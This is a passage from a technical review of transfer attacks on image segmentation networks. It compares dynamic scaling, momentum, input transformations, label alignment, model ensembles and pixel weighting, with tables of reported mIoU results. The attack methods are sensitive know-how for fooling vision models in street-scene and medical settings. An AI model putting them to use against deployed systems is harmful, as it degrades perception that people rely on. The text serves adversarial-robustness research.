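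Skip connections don't explain why perturbations overfit a ResNet-based segmentation network after five steps but take 20 or more to overfit a ResNet classifier. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the segmentation loss, which averages over all the pixels. They assume that its gradient describes the source model more accurately than the gradient of a classifier's single loss does, so the attack fits that model faster. They report no test of this assumption.

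Their own results show that averaging over pixels can't cause overfitting by itself, because the attack on the FCN also averages and doesn't overfit. Averaging might still speed up overfitting on a backbone that is prone to it. A simple test would be to compute the loss on a small random subset of pixels and see whether transfer from PSPNet then peaks later.

### The same weights at half the size

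If perturbations from the FCN don't overfit but still transfer incompletely, image scale may be the reason. Arnab and colleagues had already isolated the effect of scale using DeepLab v2, which runs the same weights on an image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. They attacked the network at each size separately, then tested each perturbation at the other sizes.

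Their iterative attack took ten steps and pushed each pixel's prediction towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. The columns below show the image size used to make the perturbation, and the values are relative mIoU on VOC, in percent.

| Tested on | 50% | 75% | 100% | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2-Res101 at 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| DeepLab v2-Res101 at 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
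| DeepLab v2-Res101 at 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| DeepLab v2-VGG at 100% | 98.9 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
| FCN-8s-VGG at 100% | 98.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| FCN-8s-Res101 at 100% | 99.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 74.1 |

A perturbation made at full size leaves DeepLab v2 with 15.5% of its original score, but halving the image size raises this to 96.9%. The weights are the same in both cases, so resizing alone is enough to make the attack ineffective.

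Arnab and colleagues say this happens because convolutional networks are not scale invariant. A filter that responds strongly to a texture eight pixels wide may barely respond when the texture shrinks to four. FCN-8s, which they trained at only one size, behaved the same way. A full-size perturbation left it with 96.9% of its score on half-size images. FCN-8s also lacks dilated filters and pyramid pooling, so the effect doesn't depend on those or on training at several sizes.

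Shrinking an image may simply weaken the perturbation, because it blends neighbouring pixels, and values that alternate between +8 and −8 can largely cancel out. When Arnab and colleagues blurred attacked images without resizing them, the multiscale DeepLab v2 recovered from an mIoU of 15.5 to 43.5, compared with 73.9 on clean images. But blending can't explain why a perturbation made at 50% scale does no harm at 100%, where nothing shrinks the image before it reaches the network.

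The last three rows of the table give less support to the scale explanation. These networks all ran at full size, so a perturbation made at full size had no scale mismatch, yet it left them with 80% to 86% of their scores. Attacking all three sizes at once lowered that by only five or six points. White-box attacks, by comparison, left FCN-8s with 15.2% of its score on VGG and 26.4% on ResNet-101. In this experiment, attacking several sizes at once made perturbations transfer almost fully between sizes but only slightly better between networks. The least-likely-class target doesn't explain this, because an untargeted version of the attack showed the same pattern on the two VGG networks.

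### How dynamic scaling works

Arnab and colleagues connected their results to a defence for classifiers that resized each image at random before labelling it. They suggested that an attacker could beat it by computing the perturbation at several sizes, and other researchers confirmed this. Gu and colleagues turned the same idea into a transfer attack. In every step they draw a ratio $s$ uniformly from $[1-\lambda,\, 1+\lambda]$, resize both the current image and its label map by $s$, and compute the loss on the resized pair:

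$$L_{DS} = \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} -\log p_{i,\,\psi_s(Y)_i}\big(\psi_s(x^t)\big)$$

Here $\psi_s$ is the resizing operation, $N_s$ is the number of pixels after resizing, and $p_{i,c}$ is again the probability that the source model gives to class $c$ at pixel $i$. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the original-size image, and the attack then takes an ordinary signed step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a 500 × 500 image is resized to between 250 and 750 pixels wide. The target model receives the attacked image at its original size.

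Attacks on classifiers also resize images, but they can keep the label because a smaller picture of a dog still shows a dog. In segmentation, the label map has to be resized too, so that it lines up with the image pixel by pixel. Suppose a cat's ear is at position (400, 100) and the image shrinks by half. The ear moves to (200, 50), where the old map may have the label "sofa". An attack that used the old map would already count the correct prediction, "cat", as an error, so it would gain nothing by changing it.

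### What fixed and dynamic scaling achieved

In the table, each cell gives the mIoU under the fixed-scale attack followed by the mIoU under dynamic scaling.

| Source model | FCN-8s-VGG16 | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res50 | DeepLabv3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VOC, clean** | 69.10 | 78.55 | 79.11 | 78.17 | 80.55 |
| FCN-8s-VGG16 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 29.79 / 12.21 | 40.32 / 20.38 | 31.95 / 9.69 | 41.19 / 23.70 |
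| PSPNet-Res50 | 44.17 / 19.95 | 5.09 / 2.07 | 37.06 / 16.10 | 6.57 / 2.56 | 38.98 / 18.57 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50 | 26.19 / 19.63 | 3.63 / 2.31 | 22.01 / 12.32 | 3.14 / 2.15 | 22.58 / 13.64 |
| **Cityscapes, clean** | 59.30 | 64.90 | 63.01 | 63.50 | 62.80 |
| FCN-8s-VGG16 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 17.95 / 3.72 | 22.39 / 7.41 | 21.83 / 3.83 | 22.60 / 7.75 |
| PSPNet-Res50 | 24.10 / 10.49 | 3.43 / 0.82 | 24.18 / 8.04 | 5.05 / 1.36 | 25.74 / 9.00 |
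| DeepLabv3-Res50 | 21.78 / 10.61 | 4.76 / 1.23 | 21.72 / 7.97 | 3.92 / 0.61 | 22.23 / 7.11 |

Dynamic scaling lowers every mIoU score. For attacks transferred from PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101 on VOC, it reduces the target's mIoU from 37.06 to 16.10, or from 47% of its clean score to 20%. On Cityscapes, no target with a different backbone scores above 10.61. Dynamic scaling improves the attack less for DeepLabv3-Res50 on VOC, where the fixed-scale attack already transferred unusually well.

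For ResNet sources, Gu and colleagues compared the fixed-scale attack's scores at step 5 with the dynamic attack's at step 1,000. Step 5 is roughly where the fixed-scale attack transfers best on these networks, and an attacker who couldn't test the target wouldn't know to stop there, so the early stop doesn't put that attack at a disadvantage. But the scores mix the effect of resizing with that of 995 extra steps, and the dynamic attack needs 200 times as many gradient computations. Gu and colleagues say transfer was already good by step 200, and stopping there would reduce the ratio to 40.

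The comparison is cleaner for the FCN because both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. Dynamic scaling lowered the average score of the four ResNet targets from 35.8 to 16.5 on VOC and from 21.2 to 5.7 on Cityscapes, so resizing evidently does more than allow a longer attack.

Gu and colleagues also repeated the resizing test of Arnab and colleagues. When a fixed-scale perturbation made on FCN-8s was tested on the same network, the mIoU was 0.97 at full size, 10.67 at 75% and 50.74 at 50%. Dynamic scaling reduced these to 0.40, 0.87 and 10.40. For PSPNet-Res50, it reduced the mIoU from 56.11 to 2.91 at 75% and from 64.0 to 21.85 at 50%. Halving the image size therefore still gives some protection, perhaps because 0.5 is at the edge of the range of ratios from which the attack samples.

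When Arnab and colleagues ran a ten-step untargeted attack on their own FCN-8s and shrank the image to 75%, the network kept 74.7% of its score. The 10.67 from Gu and colleagues is probably about 15% of their network's original score, even though they did not resize images during the attack. They used more and larger steps, and the networks were not identical, but a long enough attack on an FCN seems able to become fairly robust to mild resizing by itself. Sensitivity to scale would then depend partly on how long the attack ran.

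### Is scale really what resizing fixes?

Gu and colleagues conclude that "multi-scale object recognition" limits transfer. By this they mean that segmentation networks use dilated filters and special pooling to handle objects of different sizes, and each design does so differently. Their own scores fit this explanation poorly. Switching between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 barely weakens the attack, even though the two handle object size with quite different modules, while changing the depth of the ResNet weakens it a great deal. The matrix by Jia and colleagues shows the same pattern.

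The scale explanation could still hold if the backbones differ in the pattern sizes they respond to. ResNet-101 has more layers than ResNet-50, so its features may respond to patterns of somewhat different sizes. None of these studies measured this, and a deeper backbone also differs in many ways unrelated to pattern size.

Another possibility is that random resizing helps because it is random. When the input changes at every step, an attack can't overfit to quirks that appear only at exact pixel positions, much as random crops and flips keep a network from memorising its training images. Gu and colleagues found that dynamic scaling removed overfitting even on ResNet sources, where transfer kept improving for up to 10,000 steps. We would expect this result if random resizing were a general remedy for overfitting.

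Their experiment on $\lambda$ supports the same conclusion. They made perturbations on PSPNet-Res50 and tested them on FCN-8s. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1, so that no side of the image changed by more than 10%, improved transfer by a large margin over no scaling. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 helped further, but higher values made little difference. A 10% change seems too small to make up for major differences in how networks handle object size, but it is enough to disturb the alignment of individual pixels.

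Still, the FCN results are hard to explain by overfitting alone, since Gu and colleagues saw none on that source and resizing still halved the scores on VOC. Their finding may only mean that transfer never got worse, and the perturbations could still contain features specific to the source. One could test the two explanations by comparing random resizing with an equally disruptive change that preserves object size, such as small random shifts, using the same number of steps for both. If shifts worked as well as resizing, scale would not be the reason.

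Scale also doesn't explain why attacks transfer less well between segmentation models than between classifiers. Classifiers with convolutional backbones aren't scale invariant either, and random resizing improves transfer between them too. Gu and colleagues did show that the weak transfer in earlier experiments was partly due to weak attacks, and their evidence for this is more convincing than their explanation for it.

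### Smaller gains in a later test

Song and colleagues included "D-Scaling" in their comparison of attacks on VOC and Cityscapes. The name suggests dynamic scaling, but they group it with attacks designed for classifiers, so it may differ from the original method. All attacks had a budget of 8/255 and ran for ten steps by default. The table shows how many mIoU points each attack removed, as a range over three source models.

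| Target model and dataset | PGD | D-Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-Res50, VOC | 15.0–24.7 | 22.0–35.0 |
| PSPNet-Res50, Cityscapes | 15.9–20.3 | 26.3–30.8 |
| DeepLabv3+-Res101, VOC | 36.3–39.0 | 39.5–40.1 |
| DeepLabv3+-Res101, Cityscapes | 38.5–44.4 | 46.0–49.9 |

The three VOC values for DeepLabv3+ are identical to those of another attack in the same comparison, which looks like a copying error. In the other nine pairings, D-Scaling removed between 5.6 and 12.1 points more than PGD, about 9 on average. That supports the basic finding on different networks, including MobileNet sources. The two attacks had nearly the same signal-to-noise ratios, so the gain didn't come from stronger perturbations.

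The gain is also well short of the 21 points that Gu et al. gained from PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101. The small number of steps is a likely reason, since a ten-step attack samples only ten image sizes. Plain PGD also does reasonably well with ten steps, so resizing has less overfitting to prevent. Momentum beat D-Scaling in all twelve pairings with ten steps, though with stronger perturbations. He et al. describe dynamic scaling but do not test it. Like *FSPGD* (2025), they use DI, a method from classification that randomly resizes and pads the image.

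## Which transfer techniques from image classification carry over?

Random resizing is one of many ways to stop a perturbation from overfitting its source model. Researchers who attack classifiers have also added momentum to the gradient, shifted or shuffled the image, and computed perturbations on several source models at once. An attacker can apply all of these to segmentation networks with little extra code. Momentum helps in most experiments, but transforming the image helps in some and reduces transfer in others, partly because the image is sometimes moved without its label map, an error that can't occur with a classifier.

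### Momentum

PGD computes a gradient, takes a step and discards the gradient. MI-FGSM, the basic momentum attack, keeps a running total $g$, which starts at zero:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^t), Y)}{\|\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^t), Y)\|_1}$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the running total of gradients is kept at each step. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) gives them all the same size, so one unusually large gradient can't dominate the total.

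Suppose the scaled gradient at one colour value is +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. PGD moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the momentum attack moves it up four times. Ignoring these brief reversals should help transfer if they mostly reflect quirks of the source model. Wang and colleagues credit momentum with reducing overfitting in their classification benchmark.

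The example also shows that momentum makes perturbations stronger, because more values reach the limit. The signal-to-noise ratios that He and colleagues report for DeepLabv3-Res50 on VOC imply that PGD changes colour values by about 2.6 levels (root mean square) without momentum and 5.8 with it, out of the 8 allowed.

NI-FGSM, the version that most segmentation papers test, uses Nesterov momentum. It computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead, where the accumulated momentum is already taking the image:

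$$x^{nes} = x^t + \alpha\, \mu\, g^t$$

If the formula is implemented as written, with the gradient divided by its L1 norm, the look-ahead in NI-FGSM makes almost no difference. A 513 × 513 colour image has 789,507 input values, so the average entry of the normalised gradient has a magnitude of about a millionth. Even after ten steps, with $\alpha$ at 2/255, the look-ahead shifts an average colour value by far less than a thousandth of one level. If the code divides by the mean absolute value instead, the look-ahead is about a full step or more. Whether MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM give nearly the same results may therefore depend on which normalisation the code uses.

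### Diverse inputs and translation invariance

The diverse-inputs attack, DI, changes the picture before the source model processes it. With probability $p$, each step resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros. Otherwise the image stays as it is. He and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(T(x^t, p)), Y)\big)\Big)$$

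where $T$ is the random transformation.

The translation-invariant attack, TI, is meant to produce a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for each copy would be slow, so TI computes one gradient on the unshifted image and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel $W$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^t), Y)\big)\Big)$$

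This shortcut probably doesn't make sense for segmentation. If a network's label map shifts exactly as far as the image does, and the attacker shifts the true labels too, every prediction is compared with the same label as before, and the loss changes only at the borders. Averaging over the shifts would then return the original gradient, unblurred. Real networks downsample their input and don't shift so exactly, so the average would differ somewhat from the original gradient, but there is no particular reason for the difference to look like a Gaussian blur. If TI works on segmentation networks, it may be because smoother perturbations transfer better for some other reason.

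### Conflicting measurements

*FSPGD* tested all three techniques with 20 steps, and He and colleagues tested them with ten, both at a budget of 8/255. The table gives mIoU on the target. Clean scores in the last three rows are calculated from He and colleagues' reported success rates.

| Study and dataset | Source → target | Clean | PGD | NI | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FSPGD*, VOC | PSPNet-Res50 → PSPNet-Res101 | 78.39 | 54.73 | 33.49 | 32.00 | 64.50 |
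| *FSPGD*, VOC | PSPNet-Res50 → FCN-VGG16 | 59.80 | 45.70 | 32.94 | 37.34 | 36.80 |
| *FSPGD*, Cityscapes | PSPNet-Res50 → PSPNet-Res101 | 65.65 | 18.80 | 15.07 | 17.60 | 28.39 |
| He and colleagues, VOC | DeepLabv3-Res50 → DeepLabv3+-Res101 | 77.9 | 42.32 | 26.10 | 29.29 | 38.71 |
| He and colleagues, VOC | DeepLabv3-Res50 → FCN-VGG16 | 65.1 | 56.81 | 42.46 | 50.35 | 51.93 |
| He and colleagues, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3-Res50 → DeepLabv3+-Res101 | 76.4 | 29.90 | 13.98 | 19.25 | 25.62 |

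Momentum beats PGD in every row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In the first row it lowers the score by 21 points more than PGD does. Jia and colleagues used the same pair of architectures, budget, step size and number of steps, and found a difference of only seven points (36.91 with PGD, 29.71 with MI-FGSM). The two momentum attacks leave similar scores, so most of the discrepancy comes from how well plain PGD transfers. The networks came from different training runs, which may be enough to explain it.

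Momentum's advantage comes partly from stronger perturbations. In the experiments by He and colleagues, DI's perturbations are exactly as strong as PGD's, yet DI lowers DeepLabv3+-Res101 from 42.32 to 29.29, so that gain must come from a better choice of direction. Against the FCN on VGG-16, a single FGSM step leaves a score of 46.28, lower than PGD, DI or TI leaves. FGSM chooses its direction crudely but uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, so strength seems to matter a lot when the backbones come from different families. Momentum still beats FGSM on that target with a weaker perturbation, so strength can't explain all of its advantage.

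The main exception for momentum is transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. On Cityscapes, *FSPGD* reports 29.94 for PGD and 30.27 for NI when attacks are transferred from SegFormer, a transformer, to PSPNet-Res50. From Mask2Former, another transformer, momentum makes the attack clearly worse, with a score of 42.76 compared with 39.41 without it. It is also unclear whether newer momentum methods would do better. Even on classifiers, Wang and colleagues found several that don't beat VMI-FGSM, an older refinement of MI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

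The two studies report conflicting results for TI. He and colleagues found that it improved on PGD for every transfer except those from the FCN. In *FSPGD*, it made transfer between ResNets much worse, by about ten points on VOC, but helped against the FCN on VGG-16. The size of the blur could explain the difference. Blurring weakened the attack on its own source model by less than one point in He and colleagues' study (from 9.38 to 9.97), but by more than ten in *FSPGD* (from 7.72 to 18.28), as one would expect from a much wider kernel. He and colleagues also identify the choice of kernel as TI's bottleneck.

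DI has a similar problem on Cityscapes. In *FSPGD*, it slightly improves the attack in the row above but weakens it on other pairs. When the source is PSPNet-Res101, for example, DI leaves PSPNet-Res50 with 16.94, compared with 9.71 for PGD. He and colleagues, however, measured gains of 5 to 14 points from DI on all six of their Cityscapes transfers, although their text describes it as transferring poorly there.

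### When the labels stay behind

The DI formula transforms the image but leaves the labels $Y$ unchanged. This is harmless for a classifier, but in segmentation the labels no longer align with the transformed image.

In this example, a 4 × 4 pixel image with a cat in the top left corner is shifted one pixel to the right. C marks the cat, a dot marks background, and x marks a pixel whose old label is wrong after the shift.

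```
Old labels     Labels after shift     Mismatch
C C . .        . C C .                x . x .
C C . .        . C C .                x . x .
. . . .        . . . .                . . . .
. . . .        . . . .                . . . .
```

Suppose the source model labels the shifted picture perfectly, but the attack still uses the old map. Four of the sixteen pixels then count as errors. In the third column, the model correctly predicts "cat" where the old map has background. The attack raises the loss there by making background less likely, which makes the model more certain of the correct label. In the first column, it makes the model more certain of background, which is also correct.

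These pixels also carry most of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of the labelled class has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. If the model gives 0.95 to the correct class everywhere, each of the twelve matching pixels contributes 0.05, or 0.6 in total. Each mismatched pixel contributes 0.95, for a total of 3.8. At the start of the attack, then, a quarter of the pixels produce more than six times as much gradient as the rest, and it points the wrong way. (What reaches the input also depends on the layers in between, so the real ratio will differ.)

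Resizing can be worse. If the attacker shrinks the same picture to 2 × 2 and places it in the bottom right corner of a blank 4 × 4 canvas, the cat covers a single pixel, which is labelled background in the old map. To fix this, the attacker has to shrink and move the label map in the same way and leave the padding out of the loss. The label map also has to be resized by copying the nearest label instead of averaging neighbours, because averaging classes 3 and 5 would give class 4, which is a different class.

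The damage from a stale map depends on the size of the movement and on the scene. In a VOC photograph with one large dog, a small shift misplaces labels only along the dog's outline. A Cityscapes image contains many poles, signs and distant pedestrians that may be only a few pixels wide, so the same shift can move them completely off their labels. This would fit the results for DI in *FSPGD*, which are good on VOC and mostly bad on Cityscapes. It doesn't fit the gains that He and colleagues measured on Cityscapes, unless their resizing was milder or their code moved the labels to match.

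### Moving the labels with the image

Dynamic scaling already resizes the label map along with the image. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, extend this to any transformation that moves pixels. They split each random transformation $T$ into a part that changes colours, such as added noise, and a spatial part $T_s$, such as a rotation. The image goes through both parts and the label map only through $T_s$. At each step the attack averages the gradients of $N$ transformed copies:

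$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{x^t} L\big(f(T^{(k)}(x^t)),\, T_s^{(k)}(Y)\big)$$

It then feeds the average into the momentum update in place of a single gradient.

The justification for transforming the labels along with the image assumes that segmenting a transformed image gives about the same result as transforming the original image's segmentation. This explains why the labels must move, but if the assumption held exactly, spatial transformations would be pointless, for the same reason that averaging over shifts would be. Any gain in transfer must come from cases where the assumption fails, for example when a rotated car no longer activates the same filters.

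Liang and Pun tested the method by running four attacks from classification, each with and without moving the labels. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. I-C adds noise, shuffles blocks and resizes. SIA combines many transformations, and DEM uses comparatively mild ones. Liang and Pun attacked nine networks on Cityscapes with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, using DeepLabv3-Res50 and a SegFormer as sources. Their averages include the source model, so the table below averages over only the other eight networks, which score about 66 on clean images.

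| Attack | DeepLabv3 source, old labels | DeepLabv3 source, moved labels | SegFormer source, old labels | SegFormer source, moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 9.1 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| SIA | 15.2 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 11.0 |
| BSR | 40.1 | 10.9 | 34.7 | 15.8 |
| I-C | 30.8 | 15.0 | 36.5 | 20.5 |

Moving the labels improves every attack, and the attacks that rearrange the image most gain the most. In the white-box test on its source model, DeepLabv3-Res50, BSR lowers the score from 68.42 to only 38.62 with the old labels, but to 3.90 with moved labels. Since the attack with old labels is weak even on the model it was computed on, the cause is that it maximises the wrong loss rather than overfitting or poor transfer.

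The effect also occurs outside street scenes. On Kvasir-SEG, a set of medical images in which the network outlines polyps, BSR from a U-Net source lowered the average score, which includes the source model, from 82.07 on clean images to 63.33 with the old labels and 30.14 with moved ones. DEM again changed little, from 28.30 with the old labels to 26.96 with moved ones.

Since each pair of attacks differs only in the labels, this is good evidence that misalignment was an obstacle. It is weaker evidence of how much the transformations themselves contribute. Liang and Pun also compare against SegPGD, an attack that weights pixels differently according to whether the source model still labels them correctly. With DeepLabv3-Res50 as the source, SegPGD left the eight other networks with an average of 35.6, compared with 7.2 for SIA. But SegPGD has no momentum and computes one gradient per step,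 and the comparison doesn't include an attack with momentum and no transformation. Momentum probably accounts for some of the gap.

Even with moved labels, the attacks rank differently on segmentation models than on classifiers. Liang and Pun describe I-C as usually the strongest of the four on classifiers, but here it is the weakest on both Cityscapes sources. They don't explain why, but shuffling blocks may destroy the surroundings that a segmentation network relies on. If the source model already mislabels a road because there is sky on both sides of it, its gradient may be of little use for attacking the unshuffled image.

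### Combining techniques on one source model

He et al. combined momentum, DI and TI in one attack. Each step moves to the Nesterov look-ahead point, applies DI's random resizing, computes the gradient, blurs it with TI's kernel and adds the result to momentum's running total. They call it an ensemble attack, meaning an ensemble of techniques, and it needs only one source model.

The combination's perturbations are about as strong as those of NI alone, with signal-to-noise ratios within 0.1 decibels, so a stronger perturbation is unlikely to explain any further gain. On VOC, with DeepLabv3-Res50 as the source model, the mIoU of DeepLabv3+-Res101 falls from 26.10 with NI to 20.05 with all three techniques. The FCN's mIoU falls from 42.46 to 31.00, although the success rate printed beside 31.00 implies 34.8.

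On Cityscapes, the largest gains come from the smallest source model, a DeepLabv3+ on MobileNet with 2.2 million parameters. NI attacks from that source reduce DeepLabv3-Res50's score to 29.76, while the combination reduces it to 12.85. Between the two ResNets, the benefit depends on the direction, with a gain of five points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 and a loss of half a point from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50.

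With the FCN on VGG-16 as the source, the extra techniques barely change the scores of the two DeepLab targets, which go from 16.07 to 16.15 and from 22.33 to 22.52. Gu and colleagues saw no overfitting on such a source, so perhaps DI and TI had little overfitting to reduce. Yet in Gu and colleagues' experiments with the same kind of source, dynamic scaling roughly halved the scores of ResNet targets. Dynamic scaling moves the labels, but He and colleagues' formula for their combined attack doesn't, so their attack may miss part of the benefit.

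A follow-up from July 2026, *IGME* (He and Zhang, 2026), mainly aims to reduce computation. It chains several differentiable attack components so that they share the gradient calculation on the source model, which is the most computationally demanding step. Chaining can make the updates unstable, so the method also averages their direction along a path, in the style of integrated gradients (a method that averages a network's gradients at points between a reference image and the actual one). He and Zhang present the averaging as an empirical remedy and don't claim a theoretical basis for it. They describe the transferability on VOC and Cityscapes as competitive with other single-source attacks, and the running time as favourable compared with attacks that use several models. The amount of computation saved depends partly on the path, since ordinary integrated gradients needs a separate gradient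 at each point.

### Several source models

A perturbation that fools several networks at once has less room to exploit the quirks of any one of them. To compute one, the attacker runs PGD on a weighted sum of the source models' losses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, L_i(f_i(x), Y)$$

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, set the weights in two stages. (Later papers call their method EBAD.) They first choose each $\alpha_i$ so that all the terms start out equally large:

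$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\, L_i}$$

Balancing the models' losses matters most for object detectors. In one study, one detector's loss was nearly 60 times another's, so the second model had almost no influence on the attack. The segmentation networks in that study all use cross-entropy and have losses of similar size, and balancing makes less difference for them.

In the second stage, the attacker adjusts the balanced weights by querying the target. Starting from those weights, the attacker computes a perturbation and tests it on the target, then raises or lowers one weight, tests the new perturbation, and keeps whichever value of that weight did the most damage. After working through all the weights, the attacker starts again with the first. Because it queries the target, this is no longer a pure transfer attack, but it uses only 20 queries, while many query-based attacks need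 hundreds.

The two stages address different questions, and we can separate them using the Cityscapes results. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and no target model was also a source model.

| Source models | Queries | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res50 | DeepLabv3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.07 | 8.32 | 5.19 | 8.74 |
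| 6 | 0 | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.38 | 2.88 | 1.15 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

Without queries, going from two source models to six lowers the ResNet-101 targets' scores by another three or four points. Keeping two models and adding twenty queries lowers them by more than five, so a little access to the target helps an attacker more than four extra source models do. By this stage, though, every target is already close to useless.

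The table doesn't show how much the second model adds to the first. Cai and colleagues list single-model PGD scores of 24.18 and 25.74 for the ResNet-101 targets when the source is PSPNet-Res50, which would make the ensemble's advantage very large. But those scores are identical to the ones that Gu and colleagues published for networks with clean scores of only about 63. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD from a single FCN lowered PSPNet-Res101 from 78.34 to 6.83 and DeepLabv3-Res101 from 80.20 to 8.09, slightly below their scores under the two-model ensemble. The attack settings may differ, so this doesn't prove that a second model adds nothing, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain comes from the choice of networks.

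The targeted experiments have a proper single-model baseline. The attacker picks the class that covers the most area, often road or building, and tries to turn that whole region into one very unlikely class. The score is the percentage of the region's pixels that receive the target label. With one source model, the attack scored 10.21% on PSPNet-Res101 and 7.58% on DeepLabv3-Res101. Using five source models raised the scores to 23.88% and 16.08%, and adding 20 queries raised them to 69.09% and 69.65%. In both cases, the queries added more than three times as many percentage points as the four extra models.

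Adding source models to the ensemble didn't always help. Without queries, a third model lowered the targeted score on all four targets, for example from 52.15% to 43.17% on PSPNet-Res50. A fourth model then raised the score on PSPNet-Res101 from 11.34% to 26.13%, so the choice of models seems to matter as much as the number. All six source models have a ResNet-50 backbone and differ mainly in the layers on top, which make little difference to transfer between PSPNet and DeepLabv3. An ensemble with several backbones would better test the ensemble approach, since changing the backbone weakens these attacks most.

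## How does pixel weighting change an attack, and does it help transfer?

Attacks that use momentum, resizing or extra source models still average the loss with equal weight on every pixel. With pixel weighting, the attack checks at each step how the source model labels each pixel and gives more weight to the pixels that are still correct. Researchers designed these schemes mainly to degrade the source model's predictions faster, and they work well for that. Whether the improvement carries over to a target model depends almost entirely on the target's backbone.

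### Why fooled pixels take over

Even with equal weights, pixels have more influence on the perturbation when their true class is less probable, as in the example of the shifted cat. This is because the derivative of a pixel's cross-entropy loss $L_i$ with respect to the true class's score is $p_{i,Y_i} - 1$. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the derivative is −0.1. If the attack has already fooled the model at that pixel and reduced the probability to 0.05, the derivative is −0.95. The misclassified pixel therefore has 9.5 times as much influence as the correctly classified one, although making its wrong label more confident doesn't change the source model's mIoU.

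Take one input value that affects eight output pixels. The source model still labels six of them correctly, each with a probability of 0.9, and the attack has fooled the other two, each with 0.05 left for the true class. Suppose that brightening the input value raises the true-class score by one unit at each correct pixel and lowers it by one unit at each fooled pixel. If all other scores stay the same, the derivative of the total loss is

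$$6 \times (-0.1) \times (+1) + 2 \times (-0.95) \times (-1) = -0.6 + 1.9 = +1.3$$

The result is positive, so PGD increases the brightness value. This makes the model's predictions more wrong at the two fooled pixels and more confident in the right answer at the six correct ones. The step would reverse only if the correct pixels outnumbered the fooled ones by more than 9.5 to one.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues made this argument in *SegPGD* (2022), the year after their study of dynamic scaling. They tracked the loss while attacking a PSPNet and found that the fooled pixels accounted for most of it. However, the loss overstates these pixels' share of the gradient. A pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.05 has 28 times the loss of one at 0.9, but only 9.5 times the gradient.

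The one-step attack, SegFGSM, provides more direct evidence. It is FGSM without the pixels that the network misclassifies before the attack. On VOC, FGSM lowered a PSPNet's score from 76.64 to 36.76, and SegFGSM lowered it to 30.80. DeepLabv3 scored 37.59 under FGSM and 31.58 under SegFGSM. On Cityscapes, SegFGSM lowered scores by about five points more than FGSM did. Both attacks take a single step of the same size, so the improvement must come from a better direction. The network misclassifies only a few pixels in a clean image, but including them was enough to weaken the FGSM step.

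### Dropping the fooled pixels or fading them back in

The simplest remedy is to ignore fooled pixels altogether. Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, already did this. At step $m$ it finds the active pixels, which are the ones that the source model still labels correctly:

$$A_m = \{\, i : \arg\max_c z_{i,c}(x^m) = Y_i \,\}$$

It then adds up gradients over those pixels only, where $Y'_i$ is the wrong label that the attack has assigned to pixel $i$:

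$$r_m = \sum_{i \in A_m} \big( \nabla_{x^m} z_{i,Y'_i} - \nabla_{x^m} z_{i,Y_i} \big)$$

A pixel drops out as soon as it has any wrong label, even if it isn't the assigned one. The formula uses scores from before the softmax, so the factor $p - 1$ never appears and every active pixel has the same weight, however confident the model is. Xie and colleagues note that dropping pixels this way quickly shrinks the set of active pixels, which reduces computation.

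The drawback is that nothing keeps a fooled pixel fooled. Later steps can undo the change by accident, and the attack only notices once the correct label is back. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring fooled pixels throughout the attack works poorly for this reason. Giving them a small constant weight didn't reliably help either. SegPGD instead changes the weights during the attack. With $P^T$ for the correctly labelled pixels and $P^F$ for the mislabelled ones, its loss is

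$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW} \sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW} \sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

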